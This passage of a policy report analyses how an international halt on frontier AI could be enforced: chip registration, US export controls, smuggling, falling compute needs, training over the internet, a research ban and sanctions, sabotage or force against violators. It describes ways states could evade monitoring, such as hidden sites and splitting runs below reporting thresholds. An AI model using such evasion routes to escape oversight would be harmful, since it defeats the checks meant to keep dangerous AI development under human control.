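Packaging is a natural place to register a chip, because it is the last stage with one dominant supplier and it attaches the memory, without which a processor can do little AI work. Inspectors could also check TSMC's records against the memory makers'. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so 100,000 of them need 500,000. If the memory makers had delivered 600,000 stacks and TSMC had registered only 100,000 chips, the other 100,000 stacks would be enough for 20,000 more. Some would be defective or still in storage,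 but inspectors could ask to see them. To hide the extra chips, a violator would have to falsify records in both South Korea and Taiwan.

Koopmanschap and Barten think supply control needs three rules. Members must track every new AI chip until a monitored data centre has installed it. They must refuse by default to let chips or chipmaking machines go anywhere else. They must also shut down any factory whose output they can't track. Six of the eight proposals the paper compares include tracking production, but only three would send inspectors into chip factories.

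Chip factories already have to check who their chips are for. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency set out procedures for factories and packaging firms to vet their customers (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025)). If the US government hasn't approved the designer of an advanced processor, the factory must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't. A treaty could expand these checks on suspicious customers into a register of every chip.

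### What stopping supply can do

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than all of China's compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If members stopped production, or sent all new chips to monitored sites, unmonitored compute would stop growing almost at once.

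Cutting off supply doesn't remove chips that are already installed. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if a third of the remaining chips failed every year and China could replace none, it would still have more than 100,000 after seven years, enough to complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about nine months. A cut-off therefore has to be combined with inspections of existing sites and a search for hidden ones.

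A country might also try to build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today, and expect it to remain so for some years, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. Building one secretly would get easier if dangerous models needed less computing power, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### American controls in late 2026

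The United States limits exports to China of the best finished chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make advanced chips. Some of these rules also apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so Washington can stop a sale between two other countries.

The main limit on finished chips is based on a score called total processing performance, or TPP. It is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its score is the same.

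Until January 2026, officials refused licences to export such chips to China by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now has them review applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and do not exceed a limit on memory speed. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or exceed half the number of the same chip sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen remote users. Officials still refuse licences by default for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's B200.

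The H200 is the best AI chip that Chinese companies can legally import. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed this on 20 November and said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it (AsiaOne). He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own range of chips and were "probably many years behind". *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington first allowed the sales in December 2025. That is about 2% of China's compute.

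Chinese demand for Nvidia chips may be higher than the few orders suggest, since Beijing has discouraged purchases. In 2025 Chinese companies were paying well above list price for smuggled B200s.

Those companies could also legally rent chips. A Chinese firm that couldn't buy a B200 could generally use one in Malaysia, provided neither the chip's owner nor its parent company was based in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator that starts providing such a service later also needs a licence. Systems that recommend products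 or videos are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a total score above 12 million at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, which would need 39 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, and more than a century to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. The rule could therefore seriously hinder a Chinese company training a frontier model abroad, but it would not prevent the much smaller runs that MIRI wants to ban. Data centres already above the 12 million threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

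The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies with data centres there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to convince a factory that their chips aren't meant for a data centre.

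### How many chips get through

Epoch AI based its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of chips that allegedly left legal channels, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had to guess what share of diverted chips ever comes to light, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second kind is the size of the black market inside China, where selling such chips isn't a crime. The evidence for its size is mostly what sellers say about themselves. CNAS (2025), a report from an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the report called these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

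Customs records give some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

In the biggest known cases, middlemen bought chips legally and then apparently sent them on. American prosecutors accuse people at Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a company in South-East Asia. Grunewald identifies the buyer as a Bangkok firm, and notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. Checking the order against the buyer's electricity supply would have raised suspicion.

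The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to settle an accusation afterwards. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have the company's servers. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the missing chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal inquiry. A register of serial numbers and an inspector present at installation would have prevented the question from arising.

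Some buyers don't use front companies. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese government records to identify universities and research institutes that had acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

Grunewald calculates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of the compute available to China. This is discouraging, but it isn't quite a fair test of an agreement, because China has no duty to enforce American export controls, whereas under a treaty its police and customs officers would be supposed to help. The record is a better guide to what would happen if Beijing signed and then secretly helped smugglers. A system that only checks buyers before a sale would then fail, and members would need to know where each chip was afterwards.

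### China's own chips

China can't yet replace what it loses. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and analysts generally rate its leading chip of that year, the Ascend 910C, as comparable to an H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped the computing power of 200,000 such chips every nine days. Huawei has surely increased its output since 2025. The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was about to present new Ascend chips and wanted them to run every AI model.

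Without the best foreign machines, Chinese factories spend more to make each chip and struggle to produce enough. Software also holds Chinese chips back. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described their programming tools as unstable and badly documented compared with Nvidia's. It predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips, when they could get them, for at least a few years.

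Memory may be the tightest constraint. No Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Yet Huawei sells chips with memory that it calls its own, and hasn't named the manufacturer. The memory could come from old foreign stock, from smugglers or from a Chinese factory that has made more progress than outsiders realise. Each source implies a different number of future chips, so not knowing the source makes it much harder to count China's chips by counting its memory.

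Chinese chips are nevertheless taking over the home market. Deng reported in June 2026 that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers in China as Nvidia retreated (*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Some analysts expect domestic chips to reach 90% of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Bessent could still be right that China is years behind, because a government that keeps foreign chips out can give its own producers a large share of a small supply.

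China could also undermine an agreement despite being years behind. If its 200,000 chips from 2025 worked together as well as H100s do, they could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about five months. American controls can keep China's total far below America's, but a halt has to prevent even a single forbidden run, and China's own factories can already supply enough chips for one.

### Leverage or a second supply chain

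Supporters of the controls argue that they slow Chinese developers and give Washington something to bargain with. Good evidence supports both claims. China has about a tenth of the world's compute, and its companies go to great trouble and expense to get American chips.

The main objection is that the controls push China to build a supply chain of its own, which foreigners can't monitor. Investigators can trace an Nvidia chip through foreign sales records, but an Ascend chip made entirely in China would leave none abroad. If domestic chips did reach 90% of the market, nine in ten new AI chips sold in China would have no foreign sales record. Investigators could still find the factories by satellite and work out an upper limit on output from the number of machines inside, but they couldn't learn from either where the chips went.

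The limits on renting have a similar drawback. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are among the easiest for other countries to inspect, and their operator can cut off the customer in minutes. If the November rule drives that work back to China, only Beijing will be able to switch it off. The January rule already favours China, since officials may license an H200 for a data centre in Shanghai but presume refusal if the same Chinese company wants it in Kuala Lumpur. That makes sense to officials who fear diversion, but it puts the chips where foreign inspectors can't go.

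Selling chips to China might keep it dependent on American technology, but the results so far don't support this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, defended the H200 sales in a Bureau of Industry and Security announcement by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Beijing instead discouraged the purchases and carried on with its own programme. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national aim years before the 2022 controls. The controls probably sped up that effort, but lifting them now is unlikely to reverse it.

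Controls also make an agreement look like an attempt to contain China. The November rule states that it will "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Even the January rule, which relaxed the limits, included conditions meant to ensure that China's advanced computing would not exceed America's. A Chinese official who read both rules would have good reason to suspect that a joint halt, enforced through the same factories and often by the same agencies, had the same purpose.

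The usual reply is that Washington can offer to lift the controls in exchange for a deal, whether or not it also threatens to restrict China's trade. The Treasury could handle both the offer and the threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the talks with China. During a halt, China would still want compute to run permitted models. How much Washington could safely offer depends on how much of that compute China would keep if it later broke the agreement.

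| Offer | How Washington could withdraw it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute in other countries | Order the operators to end access | Only the results of earlier work |
| Chips for monitored sites in China | Stop further deliveries | The chips, for several years |
| Chipmaking machines | Stop repairs and spare parts | The machines, and chips from them until they broke down |

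Rented compute is the safest offer for the United States and the least attractive to China, which would depend on a rival's goodwill. Supplying chips is a reasonable compromise if each delivery follows a successful inspection. China has ordered so few H200s that permission to buy more would be worth little. Washington would have to offer something better, and do so fairly soon, because every improvement in Huawei's chips reduces what Beijing would concede in return.

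In return, China would have to admit inspectors to its own chip and memory factories. Otherwise a cut-off would cover Taiwan's output but not China's, and Huawei could supply an undeclared site in China or a foreign customer that the other members had refused to supply. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The proposed controls are not meant to enforce a halt, but if China joined one, it could use similar powers to stop Chinese companies from equipping a country that had stayed out.

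## Falling compute needs and limits on research

A hidden stock of AI chips can become more dangerous even if its owner never adds to it. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Each year, a fixed cap on training compute therefore allows more capable models, and a forbidden project needs fewer chips.

### How fast the need for compute falls

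The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which draws on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well language models predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). This means it fell roughly threefold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

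If the yearly fall stays constant, the time needed for a given reduction is:

years = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

If compute needs fall threefold a year, they fall tenfold in 2.1 years. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a halt would need 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. Satellite analysts can usually spot an unconcealed site with 10,000 chips, but not one with only 1,000.

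This calculation assumes that the violator wants the same capability throughout, uses the same kind of chip and trains for the same length of time. It also assumes that progress continues at its old pace during the halt, and that new methods help small clusters as much as large ones.

Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports its estimate as about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute at the time. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, it includes gains from post-training, the training a model gets after learning from its main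 body of data.

MIRI's range may be too high for a halt, because developers who are catching up benefit from distillation, which would help a hidden project only until it matched the best models available. The data are also thin. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* leaves out proprietary models without good compute figures, though its author says in the comments that he expects such omissions usually to make the estimate too low.

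Other researchers think progress has been slower, at least for small projects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Untested improvements would probably add less than another factor of ten, so the total gain at small scale is under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design grew with the amount of compute.

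This would help anyone enforcing a cap, because a project with few chips would benefit less from new methods. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and used far less compute than any proposed cap allows. A violator with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, would probably get most of the historical gains.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* later estimated progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters for a project that needs 100,000 chips today. Its last column uses 16 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

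| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 1,000 are enough | Time until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 19 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 15 months | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 10 months | 20 months | 3.2 years |
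| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7 months | 13 months | 2.1 years |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that compute needs fall several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that these estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. It adds that part of the progress comes from better training data, so the term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading.

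The training cap weakens at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times the cap. If compute needs fell threefold a year, a developer could match it with a legal training run in a little over six years. If they fell 60-fold a year, that would take 20 months. The older DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, used only three times the cap, so an equivalent model would become legal after one year of threefold progress. The Council would therefore have to keep lowering the limit.

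### Training over the internet

Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, so developers put the chips in one building. Newer methods let groups of chips run independently for longer and exchange less data, so ordinary internet connections are enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a developer linking several of its own data centres from a network of many independent owners.

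Independent networks have quickly moved to training larger models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents by 2025. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by a network that anyone could join. The model performed about as well as the older, centrally trained models it was compared with.

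Consumer hardware can also contribute. According to *Agora* (2026), 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model called Pluralis-8B in 40 days. They got 63% of the efficiency of a central cluster of H100s, even though participants joined and left throughout. The model has 8.6 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models read. A common rule of thumb gives the compute:

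training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The result is about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, more than twice the level at which MIRI's draft requires inspectors to approve a run. The same network would need about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and one ten times as large would need about five months if equally efficient. But GPT-6 Astra used some 36,000 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, so these networks could exceed a low cap much sooner than a high one.

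A public network is easy to notice but hard to stop. No participant in the Pluralis run held the whole model, and training continued when individual computers dropped out. A government that wanted secrecy would more likely link its own hidden sites. A company might divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part stayed below the reporting threshold.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder for them to hold their share of a large model. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But lower limits would bring many more owners under inspection, and a skilled operator might disguise the traffic.

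### Capability gained after training

A cap on training also misses some of the ways developers can improve a finished model. They can train it a little more or let it work longer on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this extra running time can raise a model's capability without a larger training run.

These gains are hard to measure separately. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The length of task that leading models can complete in half of their attempts has doubled every four to seven months. That trend combines better training with better use of finished models, so it doesn't show how much more capable a model could become if large training runs stopped.

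The danger depends partly on how many chips the extra work needs. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. If such a model becomes dangerous only when run on thousands of chips for a long time, inspectors at large data centres could still intervene. If a few chips are enough, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters.

### MIRI's ban on research

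To slow the fall in compute needs, MIRI's draft restricts the research that causes it. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A different kind of AI might need far less compute than today's methods and make the training cap irrelevant.

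The ban applies to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It includes:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training dangerous models outside monitored sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would divide this research into banned work and controlled work, which could continue under monitoring. Members of the agreement could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as materials science and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

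The restriction on training methods covers only "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" reductions in compute, which could leave a large gap for small improvements that add up. Six improvements that each cut compute needs by a factor of 1.2 would together cut them by a factor of about three. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut compute needs by less than a factor of two. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem by restricting any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, and it explicitly includes the selection and generation of training data among those methods.

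Both versions are weaker on research into finished models. The earlier one excludes techniques such as prompting, which change what a model does without changing its parameters. The later draft's examples mention only training, although its commentary includes research on running models. Governments should settle what the limits cover before signing, because a developer could otherwise argue that a better way to run an old model was legal.

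### Checking the researchers

Each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers working near the forbidden subjects and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Researchers who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it.

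The researcher's own government could observe the interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. But few engineers would reveal a secret state programme while their own government was listening, so whistleblowers would need a separate way to report. The draft promises them confidential channels, protection from dismissal and prosecution, and asylum for themselves and their families.

Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research in declared training runs. Since monitored runs could use only approved methods, an unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest that someone had broken the ban. This would catch careless developers more easily than a government that used its new methods only at a hidden site.

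Scher and colleagues think these checks are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 contributors named in technical papers from six leading developers and estimated that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They think the people essential to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

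Those numbers are manageable. If each interviewer could hold 200 interviews a year, 50 interviewers could see 5,000 researchers twice a year, and 700 could see 70,000. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative kind of AI. The count also leaves out capable engineers who could learn the published methods.

### When AI does part of the research

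The number of human researchers matters less as AI takes over more of their work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs of this at OpenAI. On about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors to Codex, the company's coding agent, added code that would normally take very high effort. A year later, the share was about 8%. This measures programming, which is only part of AI research, but it suggests the same staff can now do more.

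*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a simple way to count the help from AI:

effective researchers supplied by AI = compute used to run models × adjustment for the models' quality

A secret project could therefore expand by adding chips or using a better model, without recruiting anyone. Suppose ten people used AI agents that did the work of another 500 researchers. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 10%. With 510 people and no agents, it would be over 99%.

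MIRI's draft makes this possible because it lets people keep using existing models. Barnett estimates that the files of the top open-weight models take up around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so the largest unmonitored cluster could barely run one. But models running on so few chips could not replace hundreds of researchers. A large automated project would still need a big cluster, either hidden or in a monitored data centre where inspectors might miss what the models were doing.

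Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, two things must improve fast enough for this to happen. AI must take over more kinds of research task, so that human work stops holding up the rest, and each chip must do more research on the tasks AI can already perform. The rate of return on each must exceed 1, and he estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error.

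Research kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments and training. A halt would restrict those chips, so the risk during a halt should be lower. Even without a runaway acceleration, AI could still speed up research considerably.

MIRI's count of researchers was a reasonable guide to the problem in 2025. It would still help inspectors find a large project staffed by people, but it is now a poor guide to how much research a small group can do. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate the work.

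### Freedom, surveillance and feasibility

Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. It remains unclear whether the law violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide.

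AI would be harder to restrict because people around the world already know and teach the main methods. Research for a specific use can also turn out to advance AI more generally. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate text, which might have looked like a permitted application. Scher and colleagues would let officials change which research is banned as the field changed, but that would leave scientists unsure whether their work might later become illegal.

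Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to perform some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. That makes a ban on AI research easier to imagine, but the biologists' rules were voluntary and much narrower.

Following researchers' jobs and questioning them about their work would also give governments powers they could abuse. The earlier treaty would monitor researchers' whereabouts too. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than the agreement would, and that narrow legal authority and transparency could limit abuse. They also argue that without a research ban, ordinary home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and governments would then have to monitor everyone's computers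 or abandon the cap. This is a strong argument for watching a few thousand specialists, but a researcher whose government already uses surveillance against its critics would still have little protection.

Critics also doubt that such controls could work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who describes AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. A cap needs less control than that today, because frontier training still depends on large numbers of specialised chips. But his objection will be stronger if compute needs keep falling and training over the internet keeps improving.

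Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to track them, and that governments could hide programmes behind military secrecy. Scher and colleagues expect a ban to slow research anyway, because most researchers want a legal job and a normal career. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

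A research ban could be useful without stopping every discovery. Suppose a third of a country's hidden chips failed each year and it could not replace them. If compute needs fell threefold a year, the remaining chips could still achieve twice as much as the whole stock could a year earlier. If a ban slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the hidden stock's capability would stay constant, and if the fall were any slower, the stock would become less dangerous over time. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how far a research ban could slow the fall.

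## What happens to a state that breaks the rules

Inspectors can discover that a government is training a forbidden model, but they can't stop it. If the government expels them and continues openly, other countries have to respond. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and would allow sabotage or military force if those failed.

Any response has to take effect before the violator finishes the run. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP takes about 290 days at a site with 100,000 H100s, but less than four weeks with a tenth of America's chips.

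| Response | How soon it could slow the run | Could anyone use it against a nuclear power? | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Only when the accused agrees to stop | Yes | Lost time |
| Loss of benefits | Minutes for rented chips, months for chips the violator owns | Yes | Lost sales |
| Sanctions | Months or years | Yes, but it can retaliate | Lost trade |
| Cyber sabotage | Days or weeks, if hackers already have a way in | Probably | Retaliation in kind |
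| Attack on the data centre | Hours, once someone has found it | Only at the risk of nuclear war | Deaths, and possibly a war |

### Complaints, lost benefits and sanctions

Under MIRI's draft, a country has five days to answer a complaint and, if the Executive Council then orders an inspection, 24 hours to open the site. Even if the Council decided at once, the process could take six days. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete about 2% of a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run. This delay is worth accepting to avoid a crisis over a mistake.

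Voting is a bigger problem than delay. If the Council finds a country in violation, it can demand extra monitoring, order the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force, but the United States and China can each veto any of these. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a majority of the Council vote for the same penalties against a superpower, but the superpower could still ignore them.

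A violator would also lose the benefits of membership, such as imported chips and the use of other members' data centres. A foreign operator could cut off rented chips in minutes, but a state that owned its chips would lose only repairs and replacements. If a third of its chips failed each year and it could replace none, its training run would take about 350 days instead of 290.

Economic sanctions would probably take even longer to have an effect. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterring dangerous AI projects, distinguishes denial, which makes a project likely to fail, from punishment, which makes its consequences outweigh its benefits. Sanctions are a punishment, so they have to outweigh the benefit of racing. In the earlier example with a 5% risk of losing control, a country that raced against a halted rival scored 5, compared with 0 for a joint halt. To deter that country,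 sanctions would have to lower its score by more than 5 points, or half the value of winning the race. The country would also have to expect the sanctions to continue after it had superintelligence, when other countries might be too weak to impose them.

Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions failed against North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme. Sanctions might work better against a country that depends on trade and has little chance of winning the race, particularly if it knows about the sanctions before it starts.

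### Sabotage and military force

Both of MIRI's draft treaties allow "Protective Actions" against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, including countries that never joined or have since left. A member with credible evidence may hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

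The member doesn't need the Council's permission to attack, but the Council reviews the attack afterwards. The member must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and targets, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of attack unstated. They prefer to state it so that potential violators know what to expect and members find it harder to abuse the power.

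The drafts base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extend that right to pre-emptive attacks. Many lawyers would object to this extension, because the article refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack.

The earlier treaty also presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove what the developer intended. But a developer could exceed the limit in a year with 80 H100s, which is only ten servers. Bombing a site that small would be disproportionate, so force makes sense only against projects far above the legal limit.

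The best-known call for force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2023 Time article, he proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI. If a country outside it broke the ban, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI points out that this assumes both that members can spot dangerous progress in time and that destroying the site would prevent superintelligence.

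Hacking is less dangerous than bombing but also less reliable. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM*. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of a site's 100,000 chips on the first day of a training run, the run would take 325 days instead of 290. To delay it by a year, the attackers would have to destroy more than half the chips.

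Hackers could instead corrupt a model's training. But developers watch the model's performance closely and save copies regularly, so they could return to the last uncorrupted copy and lose only the work done since then. *Refining MAIM* describes war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

Secrecy makes sabotage easier for both governments to tolerate, because the victim can avoid a public confrontation. The drafts make this harder by requiring a public statement, though the attacker may delay it for security reasons.

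An airstrike could end a training run within hours if the attackers knew where all the chips were. Owners can respond to that threat by spreading their chips out, as the Emirates began to do after Iran named their Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments disperse data centres for this reason. Dispersal protects ordinary services in wartime, but it would also protect a forbidden project.

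### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Countries may threaten one another's AI projects even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

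If China sees that an American company is close to superintelligence, it has good reason to disable the project first, whether it fears American domination or a loss of control over the AI. If Washington expects this, it has less reason to start the project. The same applies to a Chinese project that threatens the United States.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, and that governments need only recognise it. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

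1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the site.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Governments could make the standoff safer by telling each other how they would respond to particular actions. They could also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. A government could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it avoid attacking data centres that only serve customers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see MAIM as a way to gain time for such arrangements, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

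*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers a "Threat of Sabotage" regime a possible default. It adds that the threat alone might be enough if governments restrained their own developers to avoid provoking anyone.

### Would the threat work?

Critics ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested that the trigger be thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* objects that this point comes very late and that companies will approach it gradually. If AI does 60% of a laboratory's research this year and 70% next year, a rival may never see a clear moment to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this uncertainty with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger.

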